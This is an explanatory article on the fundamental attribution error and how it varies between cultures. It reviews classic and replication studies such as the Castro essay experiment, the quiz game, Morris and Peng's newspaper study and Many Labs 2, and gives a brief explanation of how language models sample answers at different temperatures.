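# Cultural differences in attribution bias, in people and in language models

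## What the fundamental attribution error is

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to give too much weight to a person's character, and too little to the circumstances, when explaining what that person does. Suppose a colleague arrives twenty minutes late to a meeting. One person may blame carelessness, and another a delayed train. The first explanation is a dispositional attribution, which explains behaviour by something lasting in the person, such as a trait, an attitude or an ability. The second is a situational attribution, which explains it by circumstances, such as pressure, a role, luck or what other people did.

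Many studies find the tendency weaker, or easier to correct, in populations that psychologists describe as collectivist, and some researchers now ask whether language models trained on human writing show the same pattern. Much of this work uses vignettes, short written descriptions of someone's behaviour that a respondent explains or judges. A convenient score is the attribution index, the mean rating of dispositional causes minus the mean rating of situational causes. If respondents gave the colleague's carelessness and poor planning an average of 5.1 out of 7, and the train and the weather an average of 3.8, the index would be 1.3. The index measures which kind of cause respondents favoured, but not whether they were wrong to favour it, which is harder to establish.

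### Heider and the assigned essays

The distinction goes back to Fritz Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, and textbooks such as Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* still trace it to him. Heider also noticed that observers do not weigh the two kinds of cause equally. They see the act itself but have to work out the situation around it, so behaviour, in Heider's phrase, "tends to engulf the total field". Gustav Ichheiser had made much the same complaint in 1949, calling the problem "social blindness". *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) recounts that hardly anyone was interested in studying it until 1967.

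In the 1960s, psychologists developed a theory of how a sensible observer should reason about other people's behavior. Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed in 1965 that an act is most informative about a person when the person chose it freely and most people would not have done it. In 1967 Harold Kelley added the discounting principle, under which an observer should trust any one cause less when another plausible cause is also present.

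Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested the theory on 51 students at Duke University. Each student read an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question, printed above the essay, either told the writer which side to take or let the writer choose whether to defend or criticise Castro's Cuba. Readers then answered ten attitude items as they thought the writer truthfully would, giving a total score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the draft of a debating speech for which the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose.

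| Mean attitude that readers attributed to the writer | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| First experiment, side assigned | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |
| Second experiment, writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
| Second experiment, side assigned | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

The last column matters most. The scale has no true neutral point, so a score of 44.10 does not by itself show that readers thought the writer admired Castro. If readers had treated the assignment as a full explanation of the essay, they should have given the two assigned writers about the same score. About half of the gap remained in both experiments, so readers did allow for the assignment, but not enough.

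The readers also disagreed with one another about the assigned pro-Castro essay. In the first experiment, the variance of their ratings was 147.65 for that essay and at most 17.55 in the other three conditions. Jones and Harris inferred that some readers had judged the writer's attitude by the essay while others had discounted it almost entirely, so the average rating of 44.10 describes few of them.

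The second experiment largely rules out the possibility that readers had missed the assignment or did not believe in it. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech on an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference to their judgements. In a third experiment, 121 students listened to recorded speeches for or against racial segregation, whose speakers had received a list of ready-made arguments. The gap remained. When a speaker from New Jersey had been assigned a side, the average rating of the speaker's attitude was 59.73 after a speech for segregation and 89.50 after one against it, on a scale from 15 (for) to 105 (against).

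Jones and Harris noted a weakness in all three experiments. Even writers who are assigned a side choose their own arguments and wording, so a fluent defence of Castro might be slight evidence of sympathy for him. They expected the gap to vanish if the speaker merely read out a prepared text under strong constraint, and they concluded only that people "perhaps" give constraints less weight than a rational analysis would.

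### The quiz game and the name

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published the other founding experiment in 1977. Its idea resembles something Ross had learned from experience. In a recollection quoted in Stanford University's obituary of him, he described finding that he too could ask questions that showed off whatever he happened to know, and spoke of the "tremendous difference between being the questioner and being the answerer".

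The experimenters arbitrarily assigned people to be questioners or contestants in a mock quiz. Questioners wrote hard questions from their own obscure knowledge, and contestants got about four in ten right, according to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a page of study notes on the OpenStax psychology textbook. Contestants and onlookers rated the questioners higher for intelligence and general knowledge, but the questioners did not rate their own knowledge above the contestants'. The quiz showed little about who knew more, because questioners only asked questions they could answer, and the contestants would have had the same advantage if the roles had been reversed.

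Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, reproduced the effect in Australia when the players rated past behaviours. They suggested that the players may be following a norm of modesty rather than reasoning badly. That would explain why contestants praise the questioner and why questioners decline to praise themselves. It explains the onlookers' ratings less well, because the onlookers were rating two other people and had no reason to be modest on their own behalf.

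The effect also has limits. Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, a master's thesis at Massey University, ran the game with 100 students and varied where the questions came from and how many the contestant answered correctly. When the questions came ready-made and the contestant got six right, the bias disappeared. This is consistent with onlookers responding to the questioner's display of learning and the contestant's visible failures, since that condition removes the display and reduces the failures.

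Ross named the tendency in a separate 1977 paper, *The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings*. The definition, as quoted in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), is that people underestimate the impact of situational factors and overestimate the role of dispositional ones. Gilbert and Malone credit Ross with showing how much the idea could explain. Until then, research on the essay effect had stayed close to the essay experiment. Ross pointed out that participants in experiments on quite different subjects made the same misjudgement, and that it also explained why readers found the results of social psychology surprising, since they hadn't realised how strong situations are.

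### When a dispositional judgement is an error

A dispositional explanation can be correct. People do have lasting traits, as the Macmillan textbook states, and a colleague who is late every week while the trains run normally is probably careless. A dispositional judgement is an error only when a situational constraint is strong enough to explain the behaviour and the observer knows about it but fails to allow for it.

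Elementary probability makes the condition exact. After seeing a late arrival, an observer should revise the odds that the colleague is careless as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(late, if careless) ÷ P(late, if punctual)

If careless people are late on 30 per cent of ordinary days and punctual people on 5 per cent, one late arrival multiplies the odds that the colleague is careless by six, and it is reasonable to think somewhat worse of her. If the railway line closes for the morning, everyone who uses it is late. Both probabilities are then 1, so the multiplier is 1 and her lateness gives no information about her. An observer who knows about the closure and still thinks worse of her has made an error, while one who hasn't heard about it is only badly informed.

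Most constraints are weaker than a closed railway line, which complicates the argument. If nearly every student told to defend Castro would do so, the multiplier for an assigned essay is close to 1. But a reader who believes that many students would refuse will treat compliance as a sign of sympathy, which is a sound inference given that belief. Gilbert and Malone cite a 1980 study by Steven Sherman as evidence that people do hold such beliefs. Nearly three quarters of the students in the study predicted that they would refuse an experimenter's request to write an essay against their own views, although in practice compliance with such requests is very high. So some of the half-gap in the Castro experiments may come from a wrong estimate of how other people behave, rather than from faulty reasoning based on that estimate.

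Gilbert and Malone therefore propose several causes. In their account, an observer has to notice the situation, form an expectation of how people behave in it, take in what the person did, and compare the two, and can go wrong at each stage. The observer may not notice that the situation constrains the person, or may misjudge how strongly it does. Knowledge of the situation can make ambiguous behaviour look more extreme than it was. An observer who has jumped to a conclusion about the person may also correct it too little, particularly when busy with something else.

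Of the two founding experiments, the Castro essay study meets the standard better. Its readers reported knowing how little choice the writer had. The onlookers at the quiz watched the game but, on Gilbert and Malone's reading, failed to see how much the questioner's role helped, which is closer to a lack of awareness than to neglect of a known constraint. Both findings may still matter little outside the laboratory. Funder argued in 1987 that an error by an experimenter's standard need not be a mistake in daily life.

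### Explanations, inferences and the actor's point of view

Writers often conflate a preference for dispositional explanations, correspondence bias and actor-observer asymmetry. The three concern different questions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

People who prefer dispositional explanations see the person, more than the situation, as the cause of a behavior. When asked why the colleague was late, for example, they attribute it more to her than to the train. The attribution index measures this preference, which is an error only under the condition just described.

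Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer that a person has a trait or attitude matching their behaviour, even when the situation is enough to explain it. Jones and Harris asked their readers what the writer of an essay believed, not why the essay took the side it did. People can accept that the situation caused the behaviour and still infer a trait. For example, someone may sincerely blame the train for a colleague's lateness and still think the colleague a little disorganised.

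Underestimating the influence of a situation can lead observers to infer too little about a person's disposition as well as too much. Gilbert and Malone illustrate this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter instructed participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Observers typically underestimate how many participants obeyed, so they are too harsh on those who did and see nothing remarkable in the few who refused. Yet refusal was unusual, which made it a good reason to infer something about character.

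Actor-observer asymmetry is the claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and the same behaviour in others by disposition. For example, the colleague who arrives late blames the train, while the others at the table blame her. Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed the asymmetry in 1971, a few early experiments supported it, and psychologists regarded it as settled for decades.

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis pooled some 170 tests of the actor-observer asymmetry published from 1971 to 2004. The average asymmetry was close to zero, and it was zero after correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results. The asymmetry did hold for negative events, with people blaming circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, but it reversed for positive events. This looks more like a wish to appear in a good light than a general difference between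 actors and observers.

How much this finding damages the fundamental attribution error depends on the version of the error. A difference of zero between actors and observers is compatible with everyone overrating disposition, in themselves as well as in others, so the finding does not directly refute the error. Malle concluded that the evidence failed to support a general preference for dispositional explanations, but did not contradict the claim that people infer stable dispositions from single acts. Malle also doubted that the categories of person and situation suit deliberate action. If the colleague was late because she stopped to help a stranger, her reason refers both to something she wanted and to something that happened in the street, so a coder who has to choose one category will be partly guessing.

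### Individualist and collectivist populations

The founding experiments used American participants, and Gilbert and Malone connect the habit of explaining behaviour by character with the individualist tradition of Western culture. Psychologists call a population individualist if they think it stresses personal autonomy, and collectivist if they think it stresses ties and duties to a group. The United States is the standard example of an individualist population, while samples from China, Korea, Japan and India usually represent collectivist ones. These labels are generalisations that do not describe every member of a population, and researchers often assign them by country without measuring participants' own values.

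The claim that people in collectivist populations are less prone to the error can mean that they offer fewer dispositional explanations to begin with. It can also mean that they form the same first impression but revise it more readily once the constraint is obvious. Repeating the essay experiment in other countries can test this second possibility.

### Language models, prompts and temperature

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate what text is likely to come next. The prompt is the text that a user supplies, which in a study of attribution would be the vignette, the question and any instructions. The prompt language is the human language of that text. To answer, the model computes a score z for every candidate for the next word or part of a word, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one candidate at random according to those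 probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. The probability of candidate i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates j. Suppose the model is asked to rate how far carelessness explains the late arrival, and the rating 5 has a score one unit higher than the rating 4. At a temperature of 1, the odds of the model producing 5 rather than 4 are about 2.7 to 1. The odds rise to 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 1.6 to 1 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model produces the highest-scoring answer practically every time. A researcher who gives a model the same vignette a hundred times at a temperature of 1 will therefore get a spread of ratings caused by the random draw, whereas a spread among a hundred human respondents would come from differences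 between people.

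## How people and newspapers explain behaviour in their own words

Joan Miller's *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984) is the usual starting point for the claim that cultures differ in how they explain behaviour. Miller asked Americans and Hindu Indians to describe good and bad things people they knew had done, and to explain why those people did them. Their answers were close to the way people talk about one another in ordinary life, whereas the readers of the Castro essays had to guess a stranger's opinions on a numbered scale.

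Because respondents answer in their own words, a coder has to sort the answers afterwards. If a respondent says that a neighbour kept a borrowed ladder because he is selfish and because his roof was leaking, the coder counts one dispositional reason and one situational reason.

### Explaining people one knows

Miller interviewed children aged 8, 11 and 15, and adults averaging about 40. Lumen Learning's open textbook on social psychology reports no difference between Americans and Indians aged 8 and 11 in how they explained the bad acts. Among the 15-year-olds and adults, the Americans gave more dispositional explanations and the Indians more situational ones. *Cultural Differences*, an anonymous set of psychology notes, adds that dispositional reasons became steadily more common with age among the Americans, as situational reasons did among the Indians.

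Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a chart of Miller's data, shows dispositional reasons as a percentage of each group's dispositional and situational reasons combined. The cultural gap in this percentage is wider among adults than among children. The calculation leaves out reasons that fit neither category, so a group that gave 30 dispositional reasons, 20 situational ones and 50 of some other kind would score 60 per cent, the same as a group that gave 60 dispositional reasons, 40 situational ones and no others. If Malle is right that many explanations of deliberate acts fit neither category well, the score may leave out much of what people said.

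The gap widens with age, which suggests that people learn their way of explaining behaviour. Children hear adults explain behaviour for years and could gradually adopt the kind of explanation they hear most. Heider's point that an act is easier to see than its situation holds equally in India and the United States, so it does not explain why children in the two countries start out alike and then grow apart. American adults also differed from American children, so the gap cannot be only a matter of Indians learning to correct an error that everyone begins with.

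This argument has some gaps. Miller compared people of different ages at a single time, so the adults also had different schooling from the children and grew up in earlier decades. If duties to family and community increase faster with age in India, Indian adults who mention such duties may be describing their neighbours' lives accurately.

The interviews provide little evidence about error, because only the respondents knew the neighbours and relatives they were describing, and nobody had an independent record of why those people had acted as they did. The National Academies' *Cultural Variations in Cognition* therefore goes too far in treating India and China as places where the fundamental attribution error does not occur. Miller found that Indian adults gave a smaller share of dispositional reasons than Americans did, but they still gave some, and it is unknown how many of either group's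 dispositional reasons were mistaken.

### Fish, a football and two shootings

Miller's respondents described acts from their own lives, but Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, gave Americans and Chinese the same events to explain. In the first of their three studies, high-school students watched animations, some of a fish swimming near other fish and others of physical objects. Morris, Menon and Ames (2001), in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, describe one matched pair of events in which a group's advance launches an individual forward and a blow from another object launches a football forward. A viewer can attribute either movement to something inside the thing that moves or to a push from outside.

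The Chinese students were more likely than the Americans to see the other fish as the cause of the fish's movement, but the two groups did not differ over the physical objects. The difference therefore seems specific to social life, since a general habit of looking for causes in the surroundings should have shown up with the football too. The fish had no job, history or reputation to help explain what it did, so the students had to rely on what they generally expected a group to do to an individual.

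The other two studies concerned real killings in the United States. Gang Lu, a Chinese physicist at the University of Iowa, shot members of his department after losing an academic award to another student. An American postal worker shot managers at his old post office after failing to get his job back. Morris and Peng compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers, all published in the United States, explained the two crimes. The English-language reports tended to emphasise the killer's character and psychological problems, and one described a killer as having "a short fuse". The Chinese-language reports gave more space to strained relationships and to a killer's isolation from his community.

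One killer, Lu, was Chinese, and the other, a postal worker, was American. Chinese-language reporters might have stressed Lu's circumstances to excuse a compatriot, but that would not explain why they also stressed the postal worker's. Newspapers are still an indirect guide to how people think. Reporters depend on the people who will talk to them, and Chinese-language reporters may have found it easier to reach people who knew Lu's circumstances. Editors then cut the reports to suit their readers. A published explanation therefore reflects several people's decisions, and some of those decisions are unrelated to how they would explain a crime to a friend.

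In their third study, Morris and Peng asked American and Chinese physics graduate students to rate the importance of 28 possible causes of the killings, 9 dispositional and 19 situational, taken from the newspaper reports. The Americans rated the dispositional causes higher than the Chinese did, and the situational causes lower. Lumen Learning adds that the Americans gave particular weight to chronic psychological problems, and the Chinese to corrupting influences and disruptive social change. When asked what could have prevented the killings, the Chinese students more often thought of different social conditions, and the Americans of a different character.

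The American students also gave more weight to character when explaining the Chinese killer's actions than the American killer's, while the Chinese students judged the two alike. Psychologists call the American pattern the ultimate attribution error, a tendency to blame character more when an outsider does something bad. Morris and Peng concluded that their Chinese respondents showed neither this error nor the fundamental attribution error.

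### The same causes, rated in Taiwan

Lien, Chu and colleagues (2006) at National Taiwan University cast doubt on both conclusions in *Do Chinese Commit Neither Fundamental Attribution Error nor Ultimate Attribution Error?* They adapted the two stories and made two versions of each, one with a Taiwanese killer and one with an American. Each of 88 students received one of the four versions (22 students per version) and rated the 28 causes from 1 (not a cause at all) to 7 (the most important cause). The last column of the table is the attribution index.

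| Story and killer | Dispositional causes | Situational causes | Attribution index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Taiwanese | 4.71 | 4.04 | 0.67 |
| Student, American | 4.40 | 3.47 | 0.93 |
| Postal worker, Taiwanese | 3.69 | 3.81 | −0.12 |
| Postal worker, American | 3.52 | 3.76 | −0.24 |

Overall, the Taiwanese students rated disposition above situation, which would be surprising if their culture kept them from making the fundamental attribution error. Their ratings depended much more on the story than on the killer's nationality. Averaged over the two nationalities, the index was 0.98 higher when the killer was a student than when he was a postal worker, while changing his nationality moved it by only 0.07. Lien and colleagues point out that the student's behaviour was more unusual for someone in his position. He owned a gun, and he killed a professor while a bystander pleaded with him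 to stop. The postal worker's supervisor had mocked him, his colleagues also disliked the management, and there had been similar shootings at other post offices.

This is a serious problem for what Morris and Peng said about outsiders. They compared a Chinese student with an American postal worker, so a difference between the stories could be mistaken for a difference between nationalities. It is less of a problem for their main comparison, because the American and Chinese respondents rated the same two stories. Lien and colleagues object to the choice of respondents in that comparison. The Chinese students were foreigners in the United States, and some may even have known Lu. They were often under pressures like his, which may be why they gave weight to circumstances.

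In Lien and colleagues' study, a Chinese-speaking sample favoured disposition over situation, even with the material that produced the original finding. The study had no American group of its own, so it cannot show that Taiwanese students favour disposition as strongly as Americans do.

Another study by the same team was about how people judge outsiders. After Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, students rated 25 possible reasons for candidate James Soong's defeat from 0 to 100. The 20 students who had not supported him gave his personal failings an average of 69 and situational causes an average of 40. His 24 supporters gave them averages of 58 and 50. Both groups were explaining the same defeat, so the event itself cannot account for the difference. Taiwanese students, too, seem to judge their own side more kindly.

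Lien and colleagues also question the idea that people who notice situations must favour situational explanations. Some features of a situation, such as an insult from a supervisor, push a person towards an act, but others hold a person back. If a society has a strong norm against harming one's teacher, very few people will do so, and an observer who knows the norm has good reason to think that someone who does is unusual. That observer could rate both dispositional and situational causes highly. The Taiwanese ratings fit this account but do not prove it. Dispositional causes scored nearly a point higher for the student than for the postal worker, while situational causes scored about 3.8 for both. The attribution index alone would not show this pattern, which is a reason to report the two means beside it.

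Lien and colleagues also checked the coding. Morris and Peng had counted a cause as dispositional only if it would persist across times, places and company, as character, settled values and chronic mental illness do. They counted passing states, such as anger or homesickness, as situational. Lien and colleagues asked half of their students to classify the 28 causes. More than 70 per cent classed the killer's desire for revenge, his extreme loneliness and his loss of reason through anger as personal causes, but Morris and Peng had classed them as situational. The students disagreed about six other causes, including his strained relationships. The results stayed the same when Lien and colleagues rescored the ratings by the students' own categories. But the same check is worth making in any study of free explanations, because a phrase like "he was furious" could be coded as either dispositional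 or situational.

### Sports pages, editorials and crime reports

Two killings are a narrow basis for a claim about cultures, but other studies have used more ordinary news. *Explaining Real Life Events* (Lee, Hallahan and Herzog, 1996) compared sports articles and editorials in newspapers from Hong Kong and the United States. Explanations in the Hong Kong papers were less dispositional. The difference was weaker in editorials than in sports articles, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to the greater complexity of editorial topics.

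Morris and colleagues attribute the result to effort. On their account, people rely on their culture's ready-made assumptions when accuracy matters little to them, and a sports result is less important than the subject of an editorial. That is plausible, but sports articles and editorials also differ in subject matter. A match report is about named players whose skill is part of the story, while an editorial may be about a government or a law. Comparing the two genres therefore cannot show whether the result comes from the writer's effort or the subject matter.

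Whether a study finds a cultural difference can depend on which events it samples. *News reporting in the West and the East* (Nagaoka, 2004), a thesis at Iowa State University, compared the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*. The American paper gave more dispositional explanations of crimes by adults, but Nagaoka found no evidence of a difference for youth crime or media scandals. Morris and Peng avoided part of this problem by choosing crimes that both sets of papers covered, but this left them with only two crimes.

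### When the cause is a group

All of these studies divide causes into the person and everything else, so it is unclear how to classify an explanation that blames a group. If a reporter blames a bank for an employee's dishonesty, the explanation is situational, because the bank is part of the employee's situation. But the reporter may also mean that the bank is greedy or careless, which would make the explanation dispositional too, since it attributes a lasting trait to the bank.

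Menon, Morris and colleagues (1999), in *Culture and the Construal of Agency*, tested whether East Asians tend to attribute behaviour to the character of groups. They compared newspaper reports of "rogue trader" scandals, in which an employee's unauthorised deals lose a firm large sums. American papers mentioned the trader more, and Japanese papers mentioned the organisation more. College students in the United States and Hong Kong then read a vignette about a badly adjusted employee who caused problems for his work group. They could blame an irresponsible individual who shirked his duties or an irresponsible group that had failed to integrate him. The Americans were more likely to blame the individual's character, while the Hong Kong students were more likely to blame the group's.

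As Morris and colleagues concede, this result still has two readings. The Hong Kong students might have regarded the group as an actor with a character of its own, or they might simply have been paying attention to what surrounded the individual. Menon and colleagues therefore wrote vignettes in which the actor was either an individual or a group, including one about cattle that charge a farmer, knock him down and escape. In one version a single bull does this, and in the other the whole herd does. Readers of both versions rated the same kinds of cause, such as the aggressiveness of the animal or animals and provocation by the farmer. (Researchers have since put one of the vignettes from this work to language models.)

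The difference between Chinese and American readers depended on who acted. Americans gave more weight to disposition than Chinese readers did when an individual acted, but less when a group did. In the herd version of the story, Americans paid more attention to context. This does not fit a general Chinese preference for causes in the surroundings, which should have led Chinese readers to blame the farmer more than Americans did in both versions.

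Stated beliefs in the same research followed this pattern. Singaporean students were less inclined than Americans to agree that individuals have free will and follow their own internal direction, but more inclined to agree with parallel statements about organisations.

Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues, in experiments that Morris and colleagues review, found that pressure for a quick answer widened the contrast between American and Chinese readers. When they used the cattle story again and put some readers under time pressure, hurried Americans gave more weight to the character of the single bull, and hurried Chinese readers gave more to the character of the herd. A story about a pharmacy whose mix-up over medicine made people ill gave a similar result without time pressure. Americans who generally disliked uncertainty blamed the individual worker's character more than other Americans did, and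 Chinese readers who disliked it blamed the organisation's character more than other Chinese readers did.

These findings make some of the earlier results harder to interpret. In the version that Lien and colleagues used, the causes of the two shootings that counted as situational included claims that the Marine Corps produces people who behave in extreme ways, that Irish culture stresses retaliation, and that American values are selfish. Each of these claims describes a group's lasting character. When Chinese students rated situational causes higher than Americans did, they may partly have been judging groups, and a newspaper that seems to explain a crime by its circumstances could be doing the same.

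Morris and colleagues suggest that dividing causes into person and situation may reflect American assumptions, which treat the individual as the only actor and everything else as the situation. They propose counting the dispositions of any actor, whether a person or a group, and dividing the remaining causes at least into social and non-social ones. This choice can change a respondent's score. Suppose a respondent explains a failed project by rating one worker's carelessness at 3 out of 7, the team's irresponsibility at 6 and a tight deadline at 3. A coder who counts the team as part of the situation averages the team and deadline ratings, gets an attribution index of 3 minus 4.5, or −1.5, and would call the respondent strongly situational. A coder who scores the team separately finds that the respondent gave the most weight to a disposition of the team, and equal weight to the worker and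 the deadline.

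## Experiments on behaviour the person did not choose

The interviews and newspaper studies could show which explanations people preferred, but not which were mistaken. The essay experiment can reveal mistakes because the experimenter assigns the writer's position. Several teams have run it outside the United States to test whether correspondence bias varies by culture, and their results conflict.

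### Chinese and Korean readers

In *The Fundamental Fundamental Attribution Error*, Douglas Krull and colleagues (1999) repeated both founding experiments, the assigned essay and the quiz game, with American and Chinese participants. Both groups showed the bias to about the same degree.

The quiz result is less surprising than the essay result if, as Gilbert and Malone suggest, onlookers don't notice how much the questioner benefits from the role. Readers of an assigned essay know that the writer didn't choose which side to argue. Chinese readers still inferred more about the writer from the essay than they would have if a collectivist upbringing removed the bias.

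Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett (1998) also found the bias in Korea, and found a way to weaken it. In their first experiment, 202 students at the University of Michigan and a group at Sogang University in Seoul read a short essay for or against capital punishment. The writer had either chosen the side or been assigned it. Carleton College's *Choi & Nisbett (1998)*, a course summary, gives the average attitude that readers attributed to the writer, on a scale from 10 (against capital punishment) to 70 (in favour). When the side was assigned, Americans gave the writer who argued in favour an average of 60.0 and the one who argued against 23.0. Koreans gave them 55.4 and 26.2. The table compares the gaps between these ratings with those from the first Castro experiment, which used a scale of the same length.

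| Readers | Gap, writer chose the side | Gap, side assigned | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke students, 1967 (Castro) | 42.24 | 21.23 | 50% |
| Michigan students (capital punishment) | 38.8 | 37.0 | 95% |
| Sogang students (capital punishment) | 42.2 | 29.2 | 69% |

Both groups showed the bias in this experiment, which psychologists usually cite as evidence that Koreans and Americans judge alike when nothing draws attention to the constraint. But the assignment reduced the gap by 13 points among Koreans and by less than 2 among Americans, so the Korean readers may have allowed for it somewhat more even though nothing drew attention to it. Carleton's summary gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to say whether chance could account for the difference. In the 1967 experiment, the assignment halved the gap among American students at Duke, whereas the Korean gap shrank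 by less than half. The topic and wording of the essay may therefore matter as much as the reader's nationality.

Choi and Nisbett's second experiment made the constraint clearer to some readers. Before judging the writer, they had to write an essay themselves, on a side the experimenter picked, and they learned that the writer had done the same. Koreans who had done this inferred much less about the writer from the essay they read, while Americans inferred as much as before. The American result agrees with Jones and Harris, whose readers also judged no differently after writing an assigned speech themselves.

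A reader who has written an essay to order has first-hand evidence that people will defend a view they do not hold, which should bring the multiplier for an assigned essay closer to 1. The Americans had this evidence too but apparently did not use it. They may, however, have learned something different from the exercise. A student who assumes that nearly everyone follows a teacher's instructions will think an assigned essay reveals little about its writer's views. Most of the students in Sherman's study imagined that many people would refuse, and a student who expects this will still treat compliance as a sign of sympathy. In that case the two groups differ in what they expect of other people, and both could be reasoning soundly from those expectations.

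### How much an essay gives away

Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama (2002) followed up on Jones and Harris's concern that even an assigned essay might be real evidence of what its writer thinks. They had 49 Japanese and 58 American undergraduates read an essay about the death penalty. Some read one that suggested a strong attitude, and others read one that gave little indication of the writer's attitude. The students learned only after reading the essay that the writer had not chosen which side to argue.

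Japanese and American readers showed an equally strong bias with the revealing essay but differed sharply with the unrevealing one. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reports the means for the unrevealing essay on a scale from 1 (against capital punishment) to 15 (in favour). Americans rated the writer who argued in favour at 10.82 and the writer who argued against at 3.30, a gap of about 7.5 points. Japanese readers rated them at 9.27 and 7.02, a gap of 2.25.

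An essay that reveals nothing about its writer's view is the stricter test of error. Suppose sincere supporters of the death penalty write a passionate, well-informed defence three times as often as opponents assigned to defend it. Such a defence triples the odds that the writer is a supporter, so a reader can reasonably infer support. If both groups would write the same few flat lines, those lines leave the odds unchanged and the reader should infer nothing from them.

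Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of individual ratings around them. For the unrevealing essay, d was 2.47 among Americans and 0.74 among Japanese. Only about 25 Japanese readers judged that essay, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from −0.12 to 1.59, which includes both no bias and a large one. Miyamoto and Kitayama's conclusion that the Japanese showed no bias in this condition is therefore too strong. There is better evidence that the two groups differed, because the difference of 1.73 is about two and a half standard errors from zero, given a standard error of roughly 0.68, judging by the widths of the two intervals. In a second study, Miyamoto and Kitayama found that the explicit inferences readers made while judging the writer accounted for part of the cultural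 difference.

Masuda and Kitayama (2004) removed most of the clues an essay could give about the speaker's attitude. Participants assigned a speaker a side themselves, and the speaker then read out a text that someone else had written. American participants still inferred that the speaker held the matching attitude, but Japanese participants did not. Jones and Harris had expected people to make no such inference under roughly these conditions, and only the Japanese results matched that prediction.

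People who avoid the ends of a rating scale will produce smaller gaps whatever they think about constraints, so a smaller gap need not mean a weaker inference. In *Cultural differences in the relationship between aging and the correspondence bias* (2007), Blanchard-Fields, Chen and colleagues gave an attitude-attribution task to young and older adults in China, whose ratings were less extreme than those in an existing American data set. Researchers can check for a general reluctance to give extreme ratings by including a condition in which a strong inference is reasonable. Choi and Nisbett's Koreans produced a wider gap than the Americans when the writer had chosen freely, and Miyamoto and Kitayama's Japanese readers matched the Americans on the revealing essay, so such a reluctance is unlikely to explain either study's findings.

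### The death-penalty essay in 58 samples

All of these experiments compared two populations at a time, usually with a few dozen readers for each version of the essay. Klein and colleagues repeated Miyamoto and Kitayama's task as part of a project that tested 28 published findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. They published their procedures and analysis plans in advance. Each participant did about half of the tasks, and 7,197 people in 58 samples did the one on correspondence bias. Klein and colleagues compared the results with the original figures for the unrevealing essay.

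Readers gave the writer who argued for capital punishment an average of 10.98 out of 15, and the one who argued against it 4.45. The pooled d was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.76 to 1.87), and the bias was statistically significant in every sample. Readers also expected the writers to take the same side if they could talk freely about capital punishment (10.17 versus 4.96).

To look for a cultural difference, Klein and colleagues divided the samples by how "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) their countries were. They averaged each country's scores on those five features and counted samples with above-average scores as WEIRD. The table gives d for each group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

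| | Miyamoto and Kitayama, unrevealing essay | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| American readers, or WEIRD samples | 2.47 (1.46 to 3.49) | 1.81 (1.75 to 1.88) |
| Japanese readers, or less WEIRD samples | 0.74 (−0.12 to 1.59) | 1.84 (1.74 to 1.94) |

The difference fell from the original 1.73 to 0.03 and reversed direction. With so many readers, even a difference of 0.2 between the two groups of countries would probably have been detected.

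This result rules out a broad divide between the West and everyone else on this task. It is weaker evidence about Japan, or about collectivist populations in general. The WEIRD score measures wealth, schooling, industry and democracy, and only its Western component is close to individualism. Brazil counts as less WEIRD, for example, but the original theory was not about Brazilians. Klein and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and warn that comparing such broad groups may not reproduce a difference between two particular populations. The size of the bias did vary across samples. Q, the usual statistic for such variation, should be about 57 if 58 samples differ only by chance, and it was 235.65. The WEIRD division explained almost none of this variation, so something else about the samples or the way the sessions were run affected the size of the bias.

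The gap was larger when readers found the essay more persuasive. This fits Miyamoto and Kitayama's point that people respond to what an essay reveals. What readers believed the average student in their country thought about capital punishment made no detectable difference. Neither did the position of the task in the session, which the original researchers had thought might matter.

Miyamoto and Kitayama replied in the same issue of *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* (2018) with *Cultural Differences in Correspondence Bias Are Systematic and Multifaceted*. A later critique of the whole project, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), argues that testing the role of culture properly would require changes in both theory and method. This seems right for the essay task. The direct check is to compare Japan with the United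 States, but the project had few Japanese participants. *Data Prepping*, an anonymous analyst's notebook that uses about a third of the data, compares 38 Japanese participants with 794 Americans and finds that the size of the bias differed between them (p = 0.04). It also finds a difference between Chinese and American participants (p < 0.001), although those two groups also disagreed about how persuasive the essay was. These tests don't show which group's bias was larger, and an informal analysis of partial data cannot settle the matter, but the results do suggest that particular countries can differ even when the broad groups do not.

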